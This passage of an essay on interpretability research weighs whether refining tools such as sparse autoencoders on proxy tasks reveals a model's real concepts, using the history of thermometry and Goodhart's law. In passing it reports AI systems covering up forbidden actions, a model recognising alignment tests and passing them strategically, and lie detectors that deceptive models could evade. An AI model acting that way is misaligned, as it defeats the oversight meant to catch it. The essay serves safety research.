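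The other reasons are about urgency. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. These are strong reasons to build useful tools now, but they would be just as strong if those tools never led to the model's ontology.

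### Whether useful work leads away from discovery

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to this way of choosing research in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that asking which work will have the most impact, or will prove useful within ten years, steers people away from important scientific discoveries. Such discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and he thinks it's nearly impossible to say beforehand how the greatest ones will be useful. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted how his theory of mechanics would change the world, especially before he had invented it. Ngo described much of AI safety as having a "marginalist" mindset, content with small reductions in risk, and saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction. He later clarified that his harshest criticism was of other parts of the field, which he considered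 less principled than pragmatic interpretability.

Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with influencing its views, replied that many people sincerely believe they can reduce risk substantially this way, and that not everyone thinks people must understand intelligence from first principles to survive. In his view, the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements could be enough should generally favour them.

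Shah could be right about reducing risk even if Ngo is right about discovery, since safety may not require a complete theory of a model's concepts. But Ngo's objection is more damaging to the claim that useful tools lead to those concepts. A new way of dividing up a network might do worse on every current task for years before anyone learned how to use it, and a team that checks for results every two weeks would probably drop it. The DeepMind team recommends a check after about two weeks, though it lets researchers continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, and adjusts the period when experiments are slow. It agrees that some of the field should pursue basic science, but expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it.

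Gao and Ngo draw different lessons from the history of AI. Gao points out that AI capabilities improved very rapidly although nobody had a precise definition of general intelligence, and hopes that interpretability can also improve without a precise definition of its goal. Ngo thinks that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that with the rise of deep learning the field put this aside to improve scores that were easier to read.

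Both descriptions seem largely right, and together they favour Ngo on this point. Refining systems by score made them extremely capable because the scores measured what they could do. It didn't explain how they do it, which is why interpretability is needed. A similar loop in interpretability should produce tools that are good at whatever the tasks measure, so the tools would get closer to the model's ontology only if the tasks measured how well they captured it.

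### Whether success would be a coincidence

The argument relies mostly on its third step, the claim that a tool's success on varied tasks would be a coincidence if the tool didn't track real structure. How surprising that success is depends on how researchers arrived at the tool.

Suppose that a tool which tracks nothing in the model still has a 30% chance of passing any one task, and that there are five independent tasks. The chance that it passes all five is $0.3^5$, or about 1 in 400. If a team builds one tool and it passes them all, luck is a poor explanation. But suppose that the team tries 300 such tools and keeps whichever does best. The chance that at least one passes all five is

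$$1 - (1 - 0.3^5)^{300} \approx 0.52$$

This chance is slightly better than even. Real variants of a tool resemble one another, so 300 of them would amount to fewer than 300 independent attempts, but the winner's success is still much less impressive than it looks. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen explained the success of science in a similar way in 1980. He argued that scientists discard the theories that fail, so it is no miracle that the surviving ones succeed.

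The obvious remedy is to count only successes on tasks that weren't used to select the tool. Realists, the philosophers who think that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, similarly put most weight on a theory's successful predictions of things it wasn't built to explain.

Researchers used an SAE to look for signs that a model distinguishes people and things it knows facts about from those it doesn't. Steering the model with what they found changed whether it said "I don't know". The DeepMind team admits that there are many ways to cheat at this task, because many directions will interfere with a refusal to answer. The team was impressed because the search through the SAE had made no reference to refusals. This makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be for a direction chosen for its effect on refusals.

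Even this kind of success may not be enough. The coincidence claim is a version of Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapted to explanations of networks. The best-known attack on Putnam's argument, Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), lists a dozen theories that were successful in their time but false. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things were supposed to release), caloric (a fluid supposed to be heat) and the ether (a medium filling all of space, in which light was supposed to be a vibration).

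The ether is a particularly hard case for realists. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition held by the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow. He thought this was absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel hadn't built his theory to explain this, and few interpretability tools have passed such a demanding test. Yet Fresnel believed that the waves were movements of an ether, which does not exist.

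Laudan also argues that a theory can be about real things and still be unsuccessful, as Zhonghao Lu's *Handout of Laudan’s “A Confutation of Convergent Realism”* explains. Early atomic theories in chemistry are an example. A refinement loop would have rejected them in favour of whatever predicted better at the time. It could likewise reject an SAE whose features matched the model's real concepts but which was harder to train or had worse labels.

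SAEs may themselves be useful tools based on a false theory. Much of their motivation comes from the theory that superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread its most famous evidence for this theory. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's design, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with size and training data unchanged, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

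In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a related conclusion about language models by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about a Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

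If Cammarata is right, the SAE achieved many of its successes even though an important part of the reasoning behind the method was wrong. The successes would still be real, and particular latents might still match particular features. But nobody could have discovered the error from the successes alone.

### The parts responsible for success

Realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answered Laudan by conceding that a successful theory may be partly false. They claim only that the parts responsible for its success are true, or nearly so. They then have to work out which parts those were and whether later theories kept them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* discusses whether scientists abandon theories all at once or tend to keep some parts.

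Fresnel's theory is the standard example of a part that survived. When light hits a piece of glass at an angle $i$ and bends to an angle $r$ inside it, some of the light reflects. For light polarised at right angles to the plane in which it travels, Fresnel gave the height of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming one, as

$$\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)}$$

This means that ordinary glass reflects about 18% of the light's energy at an angle of 60 degrees. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of light as an electromagnetic wave gives the same formula. The height of the wave is a movement of the ether in Fresnel's theory and the strength of an electric field in Maxwell's. John Worrall, in *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*, concludes that Fresnel was right about the structure of light, meaning the relations his equations describe, but wrong about what has that structure.

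Something similar may be true of the phlogiston theory. Its supporters correctly grouped burning with the rusting of metals, both of which are reactions with oxygen. Ladyman (2011) argues in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* that the theory partly described the causal structure of the world, and that whether the word "phlogiston" refers to anything is not the main question.

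Critics reply that hindsight makes this too easy. Philosophers know that the formula was the correct part of Fresnel's theory because Maxwell kept it. Fresnel's contemporaries would probably have said that waves obviously need a medium, and so have counted the ether among the parts responsible for his success. A realist who wants to say which parts of a current theory are true needs a way to identify them before a later theory replaces it.

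Interpretability researchers are in a better position than Fresnel's contemporaries, because they can take a tool apart and test its pieces. Suppose a probe detects fraudulent emails using 50 latents from an SAE. It may succeed because these latents are the model's concepts for fraud, or only because the 50 directions together preserve enough information about the emails. To find out, researchers could train a second probe on 50 random mixtures of the same directions. If it does equally well, the first probe's success didn't depend on the individual latents, so it is no evidence that they match anything in the model. The SAE might then have captured something more like the structure Fresnel got right, such as which part of the activation space carries the information.

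The same question arises about the DeepMind team's favourite examples. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5 made it misbehave more, presumably because it no longer recognised the tests. The team notes that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the misbehaviour directly, but doesn't think this happened. One way to check would be to subtract the direction in conversations that the model already takes to be real. If the model misbehaves more there too, subtracting the direction does something besides stopping the model from recognising tests.

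In the hidden-goal experiment, some investigators had access to a dataset containing a few obviously suspicious training documents. The team says that some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. These solutions found the right goal, but their success might not have depended on how the model represents that goal.

Anthropic's May 2026 updates include an example of a better test. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two latents that seemed to stand for green. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what a network's layers compute. Both were active on the same token, and they had similar example texts and similar effects on the words the model was likely to produce. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

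They then looked at which later latents each one affected. The latent whose suppression had changed nothing was connected to latents for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that programmers use for colours, so they predicted that it would matter when the question was about a code. When they asked for the hex code for green and suppressed the latent again, the answer changed to the code for blue. The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers could say beforehand which latent should be responsible for which answer, and could have been wrong.

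The method is still far from reliable. Anthropic repeated the exercise with ten groups of similar latents. Only one latent in each group would change the model's answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank them from most to least likely. It scored 0.446 with the standard descriptions and improved to 0.355 when the later latents were added, on a scale where 0 means always ranking the right latent first and random guessing would average 0.5. People who read only the usual descriptions of a latent would therefore often be wrong about whether it causes what the model does.

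### Replacing tasks and reaching the ontology

The argument also depends on researchers noticing when a task rewards the wrong thing, which they sometimes do. Anthropic became suspicious of its alignment tests when Sonnet's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to zero, and the DeepMind team eventually stopped treating reconstruction error as a good guide. The team warns that any proxy task can stop tracking its goal if researchers optimise for it too hard, and advises them to adjust or replace the task when that happens.

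But a team's reason for replacing a task determines which errors it goes on to correct. The DeepMind team gave up on reconstruction error because reducing it didn't show what SAEs could be used for. The team hadn't discovered that SAEs with lower error had the wrong concepts, and it had no way to check. A team that changes its tasks whenever they stop predicting usefulness will correct errors that make its tools less useful, but errors that don't affect any use it cares about can survive indefinitely.

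The argument would be much stronger if it claimed that a wide enough range of uses would expose every important error, but varied tasks may not all lead to the same set of concepts. In a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a mathematician asked whether researchers might be able to cover all the relevant data with small subsets and explain the model well on each one, without any one explanation working for all of them. Similarly, cartographers can make an accurate flat map of any town, but no flat map of the whole planet gets every distance right. If a model were like this, a tool could succeed on each task for good reasons, and the loop would still have no single ontology to approach.

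Another commenter doubted that people could fully understand even one answer. To be certain of it, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, which would require accounting for the whole model. Gao's measures at least penalise a tool for leaving out structure that affects performance. A proxy task usually does so only if the missing structure affects that task, and the messy rules of thumb that the DeepMind team is willing to ignore may matter mainly in situations that no proxy task covers.

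## What the history of the thermometer shows

The first people to build thermometers couldn't check them against the true temperature, because no better instrument existed. Thermometers still improved over nearly three centuries, from glass tubes that showed only that one thing was hotter than another to instruments that physicists corrected by fractions of a degree. This is the most encouraging precedent for the refinement loop, since interpretability researchers also have nothing to check their tools against, such as a list of a model's features. A forum post, *what makes a good measurement device*, directly compares interpretability tools to thermometers. A thermometer automates putting a finger in something to feel how hot it is, and an interpretability tool automates examining part of a network to see what it is doing.

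The philosopher Hasok Chang told this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). He asked how anyone could have been justified in trusting a thermometer before there was a trustworthy one to compare it with.

### The circle

Suppose someone makes three thermometers, one with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water. They mark each liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divide the distance between the marks into equal parts. The three thermometers agree at the marks but not in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives his figures: when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

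To find out which is right, the maker would have to know how much each liquid expands per degree. But learning that requires a thermometer that is already known to be right. In general, people want to know a quantity $X$ that they can't observe, such as temperature, so they infer it from a quantity $Y$ that they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law,

$$X = f(Y)$$

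and nobody can test the law without knowing $X$ and $Y$ separately. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Others call it the coordination problem, which Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, explains using mass. Physicists need a reliable way of measuring mass to test a theory of mass, and they need some theory of mass to judge whether a way of measuring it is reliable.

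An SAE latent is a $Y$ in this sense. Researchers can see when it is active, but they have to infer that the model is then using the concept of a female name.

One way out is to pick a standard by agreement. The physicist Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people have chosen a standard liquid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* objects that this view makes the choice arbitrary and fixed, whereas scientists choose standards based on experiments and later improve or replace them.

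### From sensation to fixed points

People could feel heat long before they could measure it, but their sense of it was not very consistent. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, a tube of fluid without a numbered scale, shows no difference between the two sides of the bowl.

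People first accepted the thermoscope because its fluid generally rose when things felt hotter, but it can still be used to correct those feelings. Under what Chang calls the principle of respect, a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough overall, but it can correct the old one in particular cases. There is good reason to trust the thermoscope over touch in the case of the bowl, because the two hands give contradictory sensations.

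A thermoscope can only rank things by temperature. To attach numbers, instrument makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. According to the NYU notes, they tried the melting point of butter, the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. Boiling water seemed a better choice, but in 1776, when the Royal Society set up a committee on the matter, even the best thermometers gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit.

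The thermometers were only part of the problem. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc suspected that air dissolved in the water was making it bubble early. He spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out, even while he ate, read and went for walks. According to *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026), the water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that ordinary water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100.0°C in a metal one. By 1869 Georg Krebs had heated liquid water to 200°C.

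The steam above boiling water had a much steadier temperature than the water itself. François Marcet found in 1842 that even when water was boiling at more than 105°C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. Instrument makers could therefore hang the thermometer in the steam, as Henry Cavendish had recommended decades earlier. But around 1880 John Aitken showed that dust-free steam can cool below its usual condensation temperature without condensing. The standard had worked because air is nearly always dusty and nobody had filtered it.

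Chang concludes that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured". He means that people had to learn which vessels, pressures and impurities gave the same boiling point every time, not that they made the boiling point up. For a long while they relied on one condition, the presence of dust, without knowing it.

### Regnault's test

Thermometers filled with different liquids could agree at the fixed points and disagree in between, so the fixed points couldn't show which liquid to trust. De Luc tested the liquids by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 gave 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. He concluded that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers.

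His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton argued from one theory of heat that the true temperature of such mixtures was higher than De Luc's figure, and René-Just Haüy argued from another that it was lower. Pierre-Simon Laplace preferred thermometers that used air, and derived his preference from the caloric theory of heat. If $\rho$ is the density of a gas and $c$ the free caloric in each molecule, he reasoned, then its pressure $P$ and temperature $T$ are

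$$P = K_1\rho^2c^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad T = K_2\rho c^2$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are constants. Dividing one by the other shows that pressure is proportional to $\rho T$, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature. The conclusion is very nearly right, although caloric doesn't exist. Nobody could have used the derivation to settle the dispute, since the theory behind it was as doubtful as the thermometers.

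In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, a property he called comparability, and set aside the question of which thermometer was true. Mercury thermometers disagreed because their containers expand too. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled to quite different pressures stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C.

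This test needs almost no theory beyond the assumption that a real property has only one value in a given situation. If a type of instrument gives two values, it must be going wrong somewhere. Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside his apparatus to correct for the small amount of air in the connecting tubes. The NYU notes defend this on the grounds that an error in the correction would hardly have affected the result, and that the test was whether the final readings agreed, however he obtained them.

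Comparability can rule out a type of thermometer, but it can't prove that one is right. A set of broken thermometers all stuck at 50 would pass perfectly. The older requirement that readings go up when things get hotter excludes them. Several types might also have passed Regnault's test while disagreeing with one another, or none might have passed, and in either case the test couldn't have singled out one type. Regnault was partly lucky that air did so much better than mercury.

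### Thomson's absolute temperature

In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* that Regnault's work had given physicists "as complete a practical solution of the problem as can be desired". But he thought it had not addressed the theoretical problem. The air thermometer's scale still depended on the behaviour of one substance, so strictly it was "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". Thomson wanted a scale that didn't depend on any substance.

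Thomson found one in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot had shown that the work a perfect engine gets from a quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures it works between, whatever substance is inside it. Thomson first defined a degree so that a unit of heat dropping by one degree always yields the same work. His scale matched the air thermometer's at 0 and 100 by design, but where the air thermometer read 200, his scale gave about 180.

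Carnot's theory also assumed that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in. James Joule convinced Thomson that some of the heat turns into work, and in 1854 Thomson changed his definition to

$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the heat a perfect engine takes in at temperature $T_1$, and $Q_2$ is the heat it gives out at temperature $T_2$. If the engine takes in 400 units of heat from a boiler, turns 100 into work and releases 300 into a condenser, the boiler's absolute temperature is four thirds of the condenser's. Thomson chose this definition partly because it kept the new scale close to the air thermometer's. So even the absolute scale involved some human choice, guided by the principle of respect.

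Nobody can build a perfect engine, but Thomson could show that an ideal gas, one that turns all the heat it absorbs into work when it expands at constant temperature, would measure his new scale exactly. To find out how far real gases depart from this ideal, he and Joule forced them through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would keep its temperature there, while a real one cools slightly, so they calculated corrections from the amount of cooling. According to the NYU notes, the air thermometer was off by at most about 0.04 degrees between the freezing and boiling points of water, and was about 0.4 degrees too low at 300°C.

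The corrections were circular too, because Joule and Thomson measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers. A calculation from 1887, associated with Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier, shows why this did little harm. It describes a real gas by

$$pv = (1-\varphi)RT, \qquad \varphi = 0.001173\,\frac{p}{p_0}\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^3$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $v$ the volume, $R$ a constant, $p_0$ standard pressure and $T_0$ the absolute temperature of melting ice. The small number $\varphi$ is the gas's departure from the ideal. To calculate it one needs $T$, which is the very thing to be found. The solution is to begin with the air thermometer's uncorrected reading, calculate $\varphi$, use it to correct the thermometer, and repeat. Since $\varphi$ is so small, the starting error hardly matters. At 300°C, a reading that is wrong by 0.4 degrees changes the corrected temperature by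 less than a thousandth of a degree.

### What drove the improvement

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from knowledge they know is imperfect, use it to build the next stage, and then use that stage to correct the earlier one. He compares it to examining the scratches on his glasses while wearing them. Sometimes a new stage only adds to the old one, as when thermometers put numbers on an order that thermoscopes had already established. At other times it contradicts the old one, as when Regnault used thermometers to find their flaws.

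The NYU notes illustrate iteration with Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly using a guess to calculate a better one. Although the method can fail to settle on an answer if the first guess is bad, anyone can check an answer by putting it back into the equation, and thermometry had no equation that allowed such a check.

For this reason Chang rejects foundationalism, the view that justified beliefs must ultimately rest on beliefs that need no support. He defends a form of coherentism, in which beliefs justify one another by fitting together, and he adds that the fit should improve over time. For example, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces a voltage that depends on temperature. All three methods were open to doubt at such low temperatures, but they all gave about −40°C, which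 is close to the modern value.

Usefulness was one of the main reasons for doing the work, but it did little to decide between instruments. Regnault made his measurements for the French government, which wanted data on steam engines, but he rejected mercury at high temperatures because mercury thermometers disagreed with one another. Joule and Thomson corrected the air thermometer because it disagreed with a theory. By Thomson's own account, thermometers already met practical needs in 1848, so someone refining them only to meet those needs could have stopped then. Machin (2024), in *Evolution of temperature measurement*, credits thermodynamics with putting thermometry on a sound physical footing.

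Thermometry is therefore a precedent for refining a measure by how well it agrees with other instruments and with theory, but it gives much less support to refining one by how well it works on practical tasks.

### Whether thermometers came closer to the truth

Even in this best case, Chang doesn't claim that successive thermometers approached the true temperature. In his view, truth can't be a criterion of progress because nobody can observe it independently of their measurements to check how close those measurements are. Progress has to mean improving qualities that people can assess, such as consistency, precision and scope. If he is right, the history of the thermometer supports the hope that interpretability tools will improve, but not the strong claim that they approach the model's ontology.

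Realists think the history supports more than that. They usually argue that when differently built instruments agree, the best explanation is a common cause. The expansion of a gas and the voltage of a thermocouple have little in common, so if they keep giving the same reading, both are probably responding to one property of the thing being measured. The strength of this evidence depends on how different the instruments are and over what range they agree. Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed to within 0.6 degrees at 150°C but differed by as much as 6.5 degrees at 350°C, so agreement in one range was a poor guide to another. Instruments can also agree because they share a bias.

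Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, defends a more cautious realism that doesn't depend on finding the best explanation. He discusses Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin measured it from the jittering of particles suspended in a liquid. Robert Millikan used oil drops to measure the charge of one electron, then divided the known charge of a standard amount of electrons by that figure. The jittering that Perrin used as evidence was a nuisance in Millikan's experiment. Both methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement isn't independent support for that assumption. But neither method assumed a value for the constant, and their results were nearly the same.

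Isaac concludes that successful measurement reveals "fixed points", stable features of the world that people can describe by the distances between them on a scale. He calls this view fixed-point realism. Theories of what temperature is may change completely, but the boiling point of water will keep its position relative to the freezing point of oxygen.

His argument relies on numbers. People can rescue a failing classification by redrawing the category, as they did when they stopped counting Pluto as a planet, but they can't change the distance between 100.0 and 101.2. If repeated measurements come closer together as the methods improve, the world must be stable at that point. For the same reason, he excludes procedures that only sort things into categories or rank them.

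That seems right about the numbers, but it doesn't settle how much we can learn from a fixed point. The steam point was stable to within a fraction of a degree as long as the air was dusty, but the people who relied on it were wrong about why it was stable.

### What feature methods have in common with thermometers

Temperature is a single quantity that every object in a room has. Researchers looking for a model's concepts don't know how many there are, so they have to decide which quantities exist while they are trying to measure them. Much of what they report also falls outside Isaac's realism. "This latent is active on female names" is a classification, and if the latent is also active on "Lily" the flower, they can always change the description.

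Directions in activation space are more promising because the angle between two of them can be measured, so researchers can check whether their estimates of a direction get closer together as methods improve. However, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that the field's main score for whether an SAE has recovered a known feature compares only the feature's direction with the nearest direction in the decoder. The encoder determines whether the latent is active on a given text. An SAE can therefore contain the right direction in a latent that stays off when it should be on, and researchers need an intervention to distinguish this from a latent that also activates when it should.

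Feature methods also lack a good equivalent of the hand. A hand placed in water responds, however crudely, to the water's temperature, but a person who reads the texts on which a latent is active and decides that they are all about deception is responding to the texts. That person may see a common theme that the model doesn't use, or miss the one that it does. The model's behaviour is a better starting point because the model's internal variables produce it, but many different variables could produce the same behaviour.

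Researchers' instruments are less varied than they look. Probes and SAEs both read the same activations and usually both assume that concepts are directions, much as mercury and alcohol thermometers both depend on the expansion of a liquid in glass. Interventions on the running model are a more independent check. SAEs already have difficulty meeting Regnault's minimum requirement, because they don't reliably produce the same latents when retrained. Meeting it also wouldn't show that a tool had found the model's concepts. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, gives the same result every time on the same activations, and few people would claim that those directions are the model's concepts.

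The biggest gap is in theory. Physicists could use thermodynamics to work out what a perfect thermometer would read and to calculate the error of a real one. No theory does this for SAEs on a real language model. The explanation of feature absorption is a small step towards one, because it identified a cause and predicted the direction of the error. A fuller theory might predict how much absorption to expect at each dictionary size, so researchers could correct SAEs of different sizes and check whether they then agreed.

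The comparison is a little unfair, because thermometry also lacked such a theory for most of its history. Eighty-two years passed between De Luc's book of 1772 and Thomson's second definition. Interpretability researchers can also do things that Regnault couldn't. They can rerun the same network as often as they like with a single number changed, and they can build small networks with known features, which are the nearest thing they have to fixed points. The missing theory is a reason to doubt that refinement has reached the model's concepts so far, but it doesn't show that refinement can't reach them.

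### Measures that may never settle

Other measures have been refined for decades without ending up like temperature. Doctors and psychologists who use questionnaires to measure quality of life face a similar circular problem. They need to know whether a questionnaire measures quality of life, but they have little access to it except through questionnaires and similar reports.

Tal doubts that iteration will resolve this as it did for temperature. He cites Anna Alexandrova, who argues that whether a measure of well-being is good depends partly on ethical considerations, which vary with the situation. He also cites Leah McClimans, who argues that questions about quality of life sometimes need to stay open-ended, because respondents interpret them in light of their own lives and researchers learn from those interpretations. In *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, Cupples (2018) explicitly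 contrasts quality of life with temperature. Iteration eventually gave temperature a standard meaning and definite values, but in her view quality of life can't have a standard meaning, because new contexts always raise new questions about it.

Psychologists have nevertheless developed ways to check whether a test measures what they intend, a property they call construct validity. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a concept such as reasoning ability gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other concepts and to things people can observe. Psychologists validate a test by checking whether its scores have those relations. Scores should correlate with measures of related abilities (convergent evidence) but not with measures of unrelated ones (discriminant evidence).

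Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends this for tests of language models. Researchers who want to measure reasoning would first write down how they expect it to relate to other abilities. For example, they might assume from human psychology that reasoning goes with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. Then they would design the tests and compare the scores of many models. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which conflicts with those expectations. Either the tests are bad or the expectations are wrong for language models. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

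The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that correlations are not enough to make a test valid: the attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for abilities such as reasoning, partly because interpretability researchers have so far found mechanisms mostly for narrow things like addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. But Borsboom's standard seems better for a single feature, because researchers can intervene on the feature directly.

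A nomological network still helps in deciding what to check. If a latent represents female names, it should be active on "Lily" when Lily is a girl but not when the lily is a flower, and it should be inactive on male names. Suppressing it should make the model less likely to continue with "she". A latent that passed all these tests would fit into a web of relations, as temperature does, instead of just having one good score.

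The problem McClimans describes affects some of these labels more than others. It is fairly clear what counts as a female name. "Deception" is more like quality of life, since people disagree about whether it includes flattery, tactful silence or playing a character, and the answer may reasonably depend on why they are asking. Even if several independent methods found the same direction in a model's activations and agreed about everything it does, people might still disagree about whether to call it deception.

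## Choosing tasks without rewarding the wrong tool

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. His law is better known in a simpler form, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The refinement loop turns task scores into targets, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team warns that the law applies to its own proxy tasks. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model admits to lying, for instance by writing "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically.

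### Four ways for a score to mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from a simple setup in which someone wants to increase a goal $G$ but can see only a metric $M$, so they keep whatever scores above some threshold $c$. In the refinement loop, $G$ is how well a tool matches the model's ontology, $M$ is the tool's task score, and $c$ rises with each round. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection makes the relationship between $M$ and $G$ collapse, which can happen in four ways.

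The mildest variant is regressional. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, the tool with the highest score is probably good and probably also lucky. If luck varies as much between tools as quality does, and both follow a bell curve, a tool that scores 10 points above average is expected to be only 5 points better than average. This happens with any imperfect metric, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because people can calculate how much to discount the score. The tool with the highest score is also still the best choice.

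That reassurance depends on the kind of error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that optimising a metric too far can be useless for the goal or actively harmful, depending on how often the metric is wrong by a very large amount. Suppose a bug gives one SAE variant in ten thousand access to the answers. A team that tries ten variants will almost certainly never encounter such a variant, but a team that tries a hundred thousand will almost certainly choose one, even though its score doesn't measure its quality.

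In the extremal variant, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. For example, a sparser SAE, which uses fewer latents at a time, is easier to read up to a point. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) measured how well single latents in Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B identified a word's first letter. In the first half of the network, the latents did best when about 25 to 50 were active per token. In sparser SAEs they missed more words, partly because of absorption. The latent for words beginning with S stayed off for "short", which had its own latent. Suppressing the "short" latent made the model much less likely to answer "S", but suppressing it made little difference if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from it.

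The lie detector fails in a similar way. It detects admissions, so it misses any lie that comes without one. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime, where a relationship that people learned correctly in one region doesn't hold in another.

Causal failures happen when people raise the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a teacher who improves the school's results by altering grades. SAEs that do well on first letters might also do well on other concepts, because both results depend on the quality of the dictionary. If a team adds a term to the training loss that rewards latents for first letters, that score will rise without the rest of the dictionary improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about reward models, which score another model's answers in place of human judges. If informative answers tend to be long,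 a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and people who select answers by those scores will get longer ones that are no better.

In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals responds to the metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leaves it out because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a metric deliberately. Developers can no longer rely on that weakness, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its alignment tests and chose the actions that would pass them. Punishing a model whenever a lie detector catches it might teach it to lie in ways the detector misses. The adversary can also be human. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Researchers whose careers depend on benchmark results have a similar incentive to find whatever raises the score.

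### The letter L

Even without luck, a bug or cheating, a task can favour the wrong tool because it uses a human category. Chanin and colleagues found two latents in one of the Gemma SAEs that divided words beginning with L between them, one active on lowercase "l" and the other on capital "L". A probe that could use both latents did noticeably better than one that could use only a single latent. In a post about *A is for Absorption*, they described the merged and split versions as "different valid decompositions of the same concept". Either decomposition is reasonable as a convenient description, but the model might use only one of them.

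Suppose a model has one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l, but none for the letter in general. Researchers compare two dictionaries: a correct one with a latent for each feature, and a wrong one with a single latent that is active on both. The task is to answer "Is this the letter L?" for 500 positive examples, half of them capitals, and 500 negative examples.

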